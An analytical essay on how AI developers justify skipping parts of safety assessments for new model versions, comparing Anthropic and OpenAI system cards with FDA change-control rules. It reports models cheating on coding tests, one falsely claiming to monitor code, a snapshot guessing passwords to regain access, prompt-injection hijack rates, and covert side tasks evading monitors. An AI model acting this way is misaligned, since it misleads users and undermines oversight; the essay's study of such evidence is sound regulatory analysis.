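Offsetting is easiest to justify within a single route to harm. If a new version raises the chance of success at the weak step in the four-step attack from 10% to 20%, but a new classifier stops half of all attempts, the attack's overall chance of success stays at 7.3%. If attackers learn to bypass the classifier, it rises to 14.6%. A regulator should therefore ask for the versions to be compared both with the safeguard working and with it bypassed.

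## How have developers argued that a new version adds no risk?

A developer who wants to skip part of an assessment usually argues that the reference model's risk was acceptable and that the new version is no more dangerous. Anthropic has argued this way for several Claude models. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with each release, describe the tests it ran and the ones it left out, so outsiders can judge how well the conclusion follows.

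### Claude Opus 4.1: a small step from a recent assessment

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after it had comprehensively assessed Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) applies the company's rule at the time, which required another full assessment only for a "notably more capable" model. The two criteria were a fourfold gain in Effective Compute and six months of accumulated improvements, and the company found that Opus 4.1 met neither. The second was not met because only about three months had passed. Anthropic published no estimate for the first, so readers have to judge the gain from test scores.

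The company ran some automated tests anyway. It left out trials with human participants, expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model), a survey of its staff, and new tests by its government partners. Instead of new partner tests, it cited the partners' findings on Opus 4.

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, the number of hacking challenges solved rose from 16 to 18 out of 35, while the score on one long virology task fell from 0.72 to 0.67. Results like these make a large jump in capability unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the versions are equivalent. On a test of creative biology, the two versions scored 0.48 and 0.47, each ±0.09. If those are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to +0.12, so the true difference could be more than a fifth of the old score in either direction.

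Opus 4.1 behaved better than Opus 4 in some ways and worse in others. It gave harmful answers to 1.2% of prohibited requests, down from 2.7%. But on coding tasks that invite cheating, it exploited loopholes 12% of the time, up from 9%, and Anthropic thought it might also exploit them somewhat more often in real use.

The company also found an error in its published figures for Opus 4, the reference model. It had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%, so anyone who compared it with the published figure would have concluded that cheating had more than tripled. If the published figure had been too high instead, it could have hidden a real increase.

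The decision followed from the policy and was reasonable given the evidence. The assessment of Opus 4 was recent, Anthropic kept the same safeguards, and Opus 4.1's absolute scores on the automated tests were also below the company's next danger thresholds. The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on outside tests of Opus 4, because the outside testers had not examined Opus 4.1.

### Claude Opus 4.8: weaker overall, stronger in places

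For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic used a less closely related reference model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was its most capable model at the time and available only to selected organisations. Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview for biological risk through expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helps people. It omitted both for Opus 4.8 and ran only automated tests, on the grounds that the new model did not extend the frontier of capability.

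Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons either, and considered the chemical risk "bounded" by what testers had found with Mythos Preview. That model was good at summarising the literature, which would save an attacker time, but prone to errors that would make an attempt fail. Anthropic extended this finding to Opus 4.8 because the new model was not more capable overall on the company's automated biology tests and one organic chemistry test. The inference is plausible if skill with chemical weapons correlates with those scores, but nobody tested whether it does.

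Mythos Preview's risk sets an upper limit on Opus 4.8's only if Mythos Preview is at least as capable on every ability that matters, not just stronger overall. Of the 21 scores in Anthropic's summary of its biology tests, Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on 16, equally well on three and better on two. It also did better in simulated influence campaigns on social media. The table shows the results where Opus 4.8 did better, with the DNA result given as the number of pathogens.

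| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Predicting how well RNA sequences work (correlation) | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Campaign to discourage voters (share of goals met) | 73.3% | 59.5% |
| Campaign to inflame social divisions (share of goals met) | 55.1% | 42.1% |

Anthropic gave a reason for discounting each result. On the DNA test, it believed that Mythos Preview, the reference model, had chosen a sensible approach that the grading script wrongly penalised. If so, the reference model's true score is unknown, and the test cannot show whether Opus 4.8 is better.

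On the RNA test, Anthropic argued that a designer would build only the most promising sequences, so the relevant measure is how well a model ranks the top 5%. Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 on this measure and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. The argument is sound, but Anthropic had not reported this measure in earlier system cards, and adding a measure once a result needs explaining makes it easier to reach the preferred answer. However, Anthropic introduced a second measure at the same time, the median quality of a model's designs, which later was evidence against its own conclusion about Opus 5.

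The results on influence campaigns are harder to dismiss. Anthropic tested variants of both models with less training to refuse, and Opus 4.8 did better, mainly because it recovered from obstacles such as account suspensions. Anthropic argued that the model would still need a lot of human direction and that the released version refuses such tasks almost immediately. In doing so, the company relied on a safeguard and conceded the gain in capability. Its main conclusions concerned biological, chemical and autonomy risks, so they could still hold despite this result. However, the EU Code requires every provider to compare the risk of harmful manipulation separately.

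Anyone could use Opus 4.8, so even equal capability would not have meant equal risk. Anthropic therefore put strong classifiers on the model to guard against biological and chemical misuse. The company also considered how a widely available misaligned model might interfere with other AI companies or governments.

Between the two assessments, Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" people make weapons potentially far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the few specialists whose expertise such a project now requires. Anthropic called this a clarification and believed that its earlier arguments would hold under either wording.

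The new standard requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist, which is harder than giving significant help, so a model that falls short of it might still have met the old one. In another respect the new wording is stricter on developers, because it covers weapons that could do about as much damage as COVID-19, not only far worse ones. The finding that Mythos Preview did not meet the old standard does not establish that it falls short of the new one for weapons in that range. Without a fresh judgement of Mythos Preview under the new wording, the conclusion carried over to Opus 4.8 is based on a slightly different standard.

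Anthropic carried over its conclusions about automated AI research from Mythos Preview, but it also collected direct evidence on Opus 4.8. Staff flagged failures in a sample of about 5,600 working sessions with the model. In one session, it repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring code changes when it was not. Such failures support the claim that the model cannot replace a researcher, regardless of how its scores compare with another model's.

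### How often attackers hijacked Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 was also easier to hijack than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one test, an automated attacker hid instructions in material the model would see while operating a computer, with up to 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases. The table gives the attacker's success rates with Anthropic's extra safeguards on and the models reasoning before they acted.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one success in 200 |
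|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.11% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.61% | 14.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.32% | 21.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6.21% | 64.3% |

The attacker broke Opus 4.8 in eight of the 14 test cases (57.1%) and Opus 4.7 in two (14.3%). The strength of this evidence depends on how much the two sets of cases overlap. If the eight include both of the cases in which Opus 4.7 was broken, six results changed and all six got worse. Six changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 3% of the time. If the sets do not overlap, eight results got worse and two got better, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The attacker's success rate on single attempts was also higher against Opus 4.8, at more than eight times the rate against Opus 4.7.

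In its summary, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust to attacks than Opus 4.7 but stated that applying its safeguards "closes the gap between the models in practice". The safeguards did not close the gap for computer use, where Opus 4.8 still did about as badly as Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model. In coding tasks, the attacker's success rates after 200 attempts were about equal without the safeguards, at 57.5% for Opus 4.8 and 60.0% for Opus 4.7, but with them Opus 4.8's rate was higher, at 37.5% compared with 25.0%. Anthropic accepted this because Opus 4.8 was less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack and interrupt its work.

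That trade-off may be good for users, but it is not the same as adding no risk. The conclusion also depends on the choice of reference model. Anthropic judged the most serious risks against Mythos Preview, and resistance to hijacking mainly against Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. A regulator would want one reference model for each risk, chosen before the results are known.

### Claude Opus 5: equal scores, lower rating

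When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it again omitted human-run biology tests and chemical red-teaming, this time because it judged that Opus 5 did not extend the frontier beyond Mythos 5. The comparison was much closer than before because Opus 5, unlike Opus 4.8, did not trail its reference model on the automated tests.

On a virology exam with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47. In another test, the models had to predict which of 1,000 modified virus shells would assemble correctly. The shells came from a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in all five set-ups, partly because it corrected more decisively for misleading training data. On the RNA task, the differences were small and neither model was consistently better.

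These results are consistent with the models being roughly equal, and the order of the scores is only weak evidence of a real difference. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55 on an updated version of the virology exam. The company did not consider either difference meaningful.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 of helping to develop novel weapons. It argued that automated tests have fixed time limits and clear goals, and that their designers tune them to bring out a model's best performance. A weapons project is long and open-ended, and its progress is hard to judge. The company had noticed that Opus 5 tends to build elaborate checks that distract it from the main task. Several times, the model ran out of time after spending hours repairing a checking system before there were any results to check.

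Its main example was the 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design trial. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run, and also ranked and audited them. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two runs at different effort settings, and delivered 17 designs in one and none in the other. Partway through the run that delivered 17, it stopped trying to keep the proteins from binding to the target's near-identical relative. In the other run, it produced nothing for the last eight hours.

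### What three runs can show

The trial's count of successes is weak evidence. If the models were equally good and only one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one in three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Opus 5's two failures are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%.

Weak evidence still counts for something. Suppose one hypothesis is that Mythos 5 finishes such a project 80% of the time and Opus 5 finishes it 20% of the time. The alternative is that each finishes a third of the time, the equal rate that fits the result best. The first hypothesis predicts the observed result better by a factor of

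$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8^2}{\tfrac{1}{3} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2} \approx 3.5.$$

Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 78%. That is a meaningful change, but most people would want to be much surer before relaxing a safeguard against biological weapons.

The count also leaves out how the runs failed, which is the most informative part of the trial. Both Opus 5 runs got stuck checking their own work, and Anthropic had seen the same fault in other tasks. Because the fault recurs and its cause is visible, these two failures are better evidence than unexplained ones would be.

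Long tasks can reveal such a fault when short ones don't. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting stuck in each hour of work. It would finish a two-hour test 81% of the time but a 24-hour project only 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). The RNA task allowed two hours when the models worked from scratch, so it could easily have missed a problem that ruins longer projects. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 did at least as well as Mythos 5 on the virus-shell test, which allowed up to 24 hours. Anthropic's claim is more plausible for projects that are open-ended as well as long, and the protein trial was the only such project it described in detail.

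The trial used an early snapshot of Opus 5, and later training may have reduced the fault. Anthropic also reported only how many designs each run delivered, not whether any of the proteins worked in a laboratory. The trial therefore measured the ability to finish a project more than the ability to design proteins.

The most serious doubt is that getting stuck on checks looks more like a habit than a lack of ability. A determined user might tell the model to stop checking after an hour, or use a scaffold that assigns the checking to a separate instance. In Starace's tests, an earlier Opus model did much better on harder tasks with such a scaffold. Anthropic observed that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most out of these models, so it is reasonable to expect that many attackers would not find a workaround. But one person who finds one can share it, and a later update that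 only removed the habit could make the model considerably more dangerous without adding to its knowledge of biology.

More runs would have helped at modest cost. With three runs of each model, a clean split between success and failure would happen by chance only one time in 20. To reach three each, Anthropic would have needed two more runs of Mythos 5 and three of the finished Opus 5, at up to $10,000 per run.

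### Which safeguards the comparison justified

The result mattered because of the safeguards Anthropic chose. In its summary, Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 poses no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and that it "therefore" applied the same protections as for Opus 4.8. That conclusion does not follow, because Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public with broader safeguards that also restrict biology research with both peaceful and harmful uses. If Opus 5 is no more dangerous than Mythos 5, then Fable 5's safeguards should be enough for it. To justify the lighter safeguards of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had to show that Opus 5 is clearly less dangerous than Mythos 5, and the automated tests did not show this. The argument for the lighter safeguards therefore depended on the protein trial and the observations about checking.

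Anthropic was more cautious about cybersecurity than about biology. Opus 5 was clearly worse than Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, but it was stronger than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore gave it safeguards like Fable 5's, with an exception that lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. These safeguards were nearly the same as the reference model's, whereas in biology a model with equal scores got lighter ones.

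One argument for Opus 5's lighter biology safeguards is that Fable 5's classifiers sent many legitimate researchers to a weaker model, and Opus 5 still has classifiers that block help with known weapons. But that argument depends on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and a finding of "no greater risk" does not show that they do.

Anthropic justified omitting the human-run tests by explaining that it may skip them for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. This reasoning has a related weakness for Opus 5, because the tests could have helped show whether it pushed the frontier in biology. The omission was easier to defend for Opus 4.8, which trailed its reference on most measures.

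To assess misalignment risk, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Fable 5, whose risk it had rated "very low". It gave Opus 5 the same rating because the model was not more capable overall, showed no more worrying tendencies and was not alarmingly good at acting covertly. Anthropic also had direct evidence from monitoring its own use of Opus 5, which found attempts to get around restrictions, or to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. In one case, an intermediate snapshot tried to get back into a service by guessing common passwords after someone had accidentally logged it out.

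### When the reference model's rating changes

Opus 5 had taken over Fable 5's rating of "very low" misalignment risk, but within weeks Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" in its August 2026 Risk Report. It said that recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, though it still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" for the models the report covered.

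The claim that Opus 5 was no more dangerous than Fable 5 could have stayed true while the absolute level of risk it implied went up, even if neither model's weights changed. When a developer rates a new model by comparing it with an older one, any mistake in the older model's rating carries over. If the developer later corrects that rating, the ratings of all the versions compared with the older model may need correcting too.

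Simple mistakes in one model's report can also carry over to the next. The executive summary of the Fable 5 system card originally listed the misalignment risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June 2026 to match the detailed assessment later in the card. Before then, a reader who took the rating from the summary would have used the wrong rating when assessing the next model.

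Anthropic relied less on borrowed findings for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which were released in September and are again one model with two sets of safeguards. The company brought back the human-run biology tests. Experts who had tested both generations rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful with biological weapons than Mythos 5, although the automated tests suggested modest gains. Opus 5 has no such expert ratings, so nobody knows whether they would have matched the automated test results or Anthropic's impression from the protein trial.

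Another exercise tested whether a model can stand in for scarce specialists. Five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Only two teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell these teams from the others, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

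It still judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. It based this judgement on evidence about the new version itself, which rarely produced new ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. It also kept Fable 5's broader biology safeguards.

Mythos 5.1 was also better than Mythos Preview at hiding what it was doing. It did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well in LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitoring system noticing. Anthropic argued that this did not greatly weaken its oversight, because it had switched to a stronger model for monitoring. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it, compared with 15% in both settings for Mythos Preview against the old monitor.

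Comparing each model together with the monitor in use at the time is the right approach, since risk depends on both. But the figures only partly support the conclusion. With extended reasoning, the result was slightly better than before, but without it, the success rate was nearly 50% higher. Whether a change of that size is "significant" depends on the equivalence margin, which the company had not stated.

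### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it argued that the model behaved more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, not that it was no more capable. According to OpenAI (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes Astra as responding more safely than Sol to difficult requests, taken from real use and from people trying to provoke bad answers. OpenAI called the result a Pareto improvement, meaning that Astra handled unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones.

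Evidence about propensity and safeguards is useful, but it does not show whether total risk rose or fell. If a new version complies with half as many dangerous requests but makes each attack three times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 50%.

After the launch, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, and on 22 September it noted that it had added Astra's results on the updated tests to the system card. Anyone who uses Astra as a reference model can now compare a successor with it on the same tests.

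A week later, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card to cover Dots, new always-on agents that run on the model. OpenAI described them as built on existing model and agent capabilities. Reusing the old assessment makes sense for the model's knowledge and skills, but less so for risks that depend on how long an agent runs and how closely anyone watches it. Suppose Astra did something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 hours of work. A person who used it for an hour a day would see this happen about once in 27 years, but an agent that never stopped would do it about every 14 months.

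## What should an equivalence claim contain, and who should check it?

For its system cards, Anthropic chose the reference models and tests, interpreted the results, and stated no equivalence margins beforehand. Makers of medical AI have less freedom. To make significant changes to a device without going back to the FDA each time, they must first agree on the tests and pass marks with the agency.

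### Changes agreed in advance

The FDA explained in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, that it had typically cleared only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. Later changes would probably need a new review. (A chatbot that draws its answers at random is not locked in this sense, even if its weights never change.) In December 2022 Congress added another option, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

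The agency's final guidance on these plans for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol that fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests and the acceptance limits, and explains how the update will reach users
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

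One of the FDA's examples is a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) within a stated margin of the original's. If the retrained monitor meets both requirements, the manufacturer can release it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer has to record the failure and drop the change, and may test again only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks an injunction or seizure of the device.

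In a variant of the example, the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but needs a new submission, because the plan contained no tests for predictions. In another example, a maker of ventilator software has to change the standard it uses to judge whether answers are correct. It also needs a new submission, even though the plan covered the retraining.

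A plan has to be narrow for this to work. In the FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), a webinar on plans for all kinds of devices, officials advised manufacturers to include only a few specific changes that they can test. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes Apple's plan for the watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms. The plan listed the permitted changes to the algorithms and the tests for showing equivalence with the cleared version.

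The developer of a general-purpose model could write a plan like this for a new system prompt or a retuned classifier, but hardly for months of new post-training, because nobody can list in advance the skills the model might gain. Advertising also matters less for a chatbot, since users can find and use a dangerous skill the developer never mentioned.

### Which version counts as the predicate

In a 510(k) comparison, the older device is called the predicate. If the predicate has a change control plan, the U.S. Code allows a comparison only with the version that the FDA cleared, before any planned changes. This is probably because the FDA has reviewed the evidence for the cleared version but has seen only a plan for the later ones.

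The rule also helps keep small losses from adding up over a series of updates. For the same reason, the FDA asks manufacturers to test each changed version against the original, which limits the total loss, and against the latest version, which isolates the effect of the new update. A changed version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The same rule would suit general-purpose models. A version released based on a comparison could not become a reference model until it had a full assessment of its own.

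### The record of medical AI updates

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through 567 FDA approvals up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them at least once, a median of 17 months after the previous approval. Only six devices were reportedly retrained on new data, while 55 gained a new prediction task, such as finding fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. Another 22 reports mentioned a changed model without giving details, so the true number of retrained devices may be higher.

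To test the effect of retraining, the researchers then trained models to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays from one of three US hospital sites and retrained each on 5,000 X-rays from another site. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the most striking case, a model trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and retrained on X-rays from a Boston hospital.

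| | AUC at the NIH | AUC in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.835 | 0.645 |
| After retraining | 0.691 | 0.883 |

Across the six combinations of sites, retraining raised the AUC at the new site by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the original site by 0.176. Other retraining methods, such as mixing in some of the old X-rays, might do less damage. But a tester who checked the updated model only in Boston would have seen a large improvement and missed the large loss at the original site. Similarly, a developer who retrains a chatbot for programming has to retest everything else the old assessment covered.

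Recalls are a poor guide to failures of this kind in devices cleared by comparison. Wu and colleagues point out that the FDA does not require manufacturers to keep measuring the performance of devices cleared through a 510(k), and a device that gets worse at a new hospital without anyone noticing may never be recalled. They cite a widely used sepsis prediction model that outside researchers found to be much less accurate in a new hospital than first reported. A comparison of recall rates would also have to account for how risky the devices on each regulatory route are.

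Critics and defenders of the system disagree mainly about how much a comparison can cover. Wu and colleagues argue that the cost of a new review discourages retraining, and that change control plans still leave manufacturers with much of that cost. They want the FDA to let manufacturers retrain and validate a separate model for each site. In its defence, the system can handle even a language model if the device is narrow enough. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the example of UpDoc, which the FDA cleared through a 510(k) in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation but a fixed protocol for the decisions, so there is far less to compare than with a chatbot that handles both.

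### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that generate text or other open-ended output. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not binding, and comments closed on 19 October. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency's usual method is to test a representative sample, but it conceded that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

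Its alternative resembles the way doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks of knowledge, safety and other skills. The manufacturer would then check it in more realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside doctors without letting it affect patients. After an update, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks and compare the results.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release captures one version in one population, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. Lenz also sees a more basic gap, since the FDA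 does not explain how manufacturers should set acceptance criteria for devices with such varied outputs.

Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for some testing when failures are frequent, visible and reversible, but a poor one when the first failure could be a catastrophe. A developer could therefore rely on monitoring more to catch flattery than to catch help with biological weapons.

Many medical devices run on another company's model, which can change without the device maker's involvement. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options the FDA is considering for changes to a device, from keeping internal records to getting the agency's authorisation first. The FDA might also let model developers file confidential information that device makers could refer to in their own submissions. Innolitics adds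 that such a file could include a commitment to announce updates, but that the FDA recognises developers' "limited incentive to disclose". In the EU, the AI Office was still preparing guidelines in June 2026 on when a change to a high-risk system counts as a "substantial modification", according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

### A claim for a hypothetical update

Suppose a developer fully assessed version 4.0 of its chatbot in January and wants to release version 4.1 in June without repeating the whole assessment. Its equivalence claim starts with a record of what changed. The versions share a base model, tools, system prompt and classifiers, but 4.1 has had six more weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks and a new reward for refusing fewer harmless requests. A reviewer can see from this that 4.1 might be better at attacking software and might refuse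 too few harmful requests. A digital fingerprint of the weights shows that the developer tested the files it will release, not an earlier snapshot.

The reference model is version 4.0. If the developer had released minor updates since January, it would also compare 4.1 with the latest of them, but the comparison with 4.0 would determine whether the equivalence claim holds.

For each serious risk, the developer describes how the harm would happen, identifies the step that holds attackers back, and chooses a test for that step. It gives the regulator its tests, margins and method of analysis before training ends. The table shows five of the tests, with differences in percentage points. The margin for flattery applies in both directions because a chatbot can also be too cold.

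| Outcome measured | Items | Margin | Change from 4.0 to 4.1 (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns a known software flaw into a working attack | 400 | +4 | +9.0 (6.0 to 12.0) | Fail |
| Finds the fault in a failed biology procedure | 1,000 | +3 | +0.4 (−1.5 to 2.3) | Pass |
| Complies with a dangerous request | 2,500 | +0.5 | +0.04 (−0.2 to 0.3) | Pass |
| Gets round a restriction while working as an agent | 1,500 | +1 | −0.1 (−0.6 to 0.4) | Pass |
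| Flatters the user | 1,000 | ±3 | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.6) | Pass |

The four-point margin for software attacks is a compromise. Version 4.0 succeeds at 12% of those tasks, so a rise of four points would increase an attacker's overall chance of success by a third if these tasks are the limiting step in an attack. But at 10% churn, a one-point margin would require about 6,200 tasks, and the developer has only 400. The developer should state this limitation in the claim so that the regulator can decide whether a test this coarse is good enough.

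Both versions should attempt the same test items, and the developer should put equal effort into getting the best performance from each. For each version, the claim should list the staff time and computing budget used and the set-ups tried.

The developer also looks for differences it did not foresee. A language model compares the two versions' answers to ordinary prompts and finds that 4.1 asks fewer clarifying questions. Comparing the versions' internals shows a change in a feature that is active when the model has to ask for permission. Neither finding has a margin, so the claim describes how the developer followed up. Both findings suggest that 4.1 might act without checking first, so the developer adds longer tests of agents working under restrictions.

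The claim then lists what the developer did not test: languages other than English, agent runs longer than eight hours, and copies that customers had fine-tuned. A regulator could accept the claim for the ordinary chatbot but not for an agent that runs continuously.

Finally, the developer commits to monitoring 4.1 and states what would lead it to withdraw that version. Suppose version 4.0 tries to get around a restriction in one session in 10,000, and the developer screens 100,000 sessions a day. It can expect about ten cases a day, so it might decide to withdraw 4.1 after any day with 20 or more. If 4.1 tries this as often as 4.0 did, it would trigger a false alarm about once in 290 days. If it tries twice as often, it would trigger the alarm on about half of days, and if three times as often, on 98% of them. To withdraw 4.1 quickly, the developer has to keep 4.0 ready to run. It cannot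 make this commitment if people can download the weights.

### What happens when one item fails

Version 4.1 fails the equivalence test on software attacks, and more data is unlikely to change this result because the whole interval lies above the margin. The success rate rose from 12% to 21%, which would increase an attacker's overall chance of success by 75% if this is the limiting step.

The developer therefore has to carry out a new assessment of cyber risk. Outside experts use 4.1 to attack realistic networks, both with its classifiers working and with them bypassed, and the developer judges the risk in absolute terms. It can still rely on the old assessments of the other risks, much as developers compare each risk separately under the EU Code.

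Before accepting this, a reviewer should ask why the item failed. If 4.1 writes better attacks because it keeps working longer on difficult tasks, it may also do better at biology projects that take days, and 1,000 short questions would not reveal that. The reviewer could then ask for one long biology test without re-examining everything else.

Suppose the new assessment finds the cyber risk acceptable with a stricter classifier. The developer then repeats the tests that the classifier could affect, such as those for refusals. After release, 4.1 becomes the reference model for cyber risk, while 4.0 remains the reference for the other risks. If the developer instead retrains 4.1 to remove the skill, it has to repeat every comparison with fresh questions, because the retraining could have changed anything.

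### Who picks the tests and holds the data

The developer has the weights, the training records and the engineers, so it can run tests sooner and more cheaply than anyone else, but it also gains the most from a pass. An outside evaluator has less at stake, but it has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays it and can replace it. A government institute does not need the developer's business and can hold test material that is too dangerous to share, but it may lack staff and computing power, and its government may want the country's companies to release models quickly.

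These strengths suggest dividing the work. The regulator should approve the margins, since they determine how much extra risk the public bears. An independent body could choose the test items and hold the answers. The developer could run the large routine tests and keep the raw outputs for others to rescore, and a government institute could run the few tests that need secret knowledge. The FDA is considering something similar for medical devices, and according to Arnold & Porter, it asks whether independent third parties could maintain test data, run parts of an assessment or judge the answers. Innolitics reports that any such judge, including a language model, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have relied on Opus 4.7 to grade Opus 4.8.

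Secret tests make it harder for a developer to train towards the comparison, but the secrecy wears off with use. Even a bare verdict of pass or fail gives something away. Suppose a developer submits 20 candidate versions, each of them exactly as much riskier than the reference as the margin allows. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If luck acts independently on each, the chance that at least one passes is

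$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The independent body therefore has to limit the number of attempts or use new questions each time. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it.

If the evaluator sends secret questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. Sending the model's weights to the evaluator instead gives thieves a second place to steal them from. One compromise is for the evaluator's staff to run the tests on a locked-down computer on the developer's premises and delete the questions afterwards. This protects both sides' secrets fairly well but costs more than sending questions over the internet. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune both versions, which makes it harder to hide a skill by training the model to fail the tests.

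Full independent checks of every update would be expensive, and checking a random sample may be enough for small updates. If the independent body fully checks one update in five, chosen at random after the developer has submitted its claim, a developer that misreports every time has an 89% chance of being checked at least once in ten updates. Random checks deter misreporting only if they would detect it and the penalty is severe. Major updates, and any that could affect the risk of the worst harms, still need a check every time.

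Confidentiality is a better reason for limiting who sees the evidence than for withholding it from everyone. The developer can publish its margins, overall results and list of omissions without revealing its training methods or any dangerous test questions. The regulator can see the rest in confidence, as the FDA would see the files it has proposed for underlying models.

Delay is hardest to justify when the update is a safety fix. Suppose attackers use a newly discovered jailbreak to get 50 harmful answers a day. A three-week review of the fix would allow 1,050 more. Two days after OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it changed the system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. Requiring approval before these changes would have prolonged the harm.

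A developer should not need new approval to return to a version that has already passed a full assessment, unless it withdrew that version for safety reasons. For other urgent fixes, the developer and the regulator could agree on a change control plan in advance. The plan might let the developer tighten a classifier or patch a system prompt after a day of core tests, and require the full comparison within a month. The regulator would have to define "urgent" narrowly, because a developer could otherwise attach a larger change to a safety fix.
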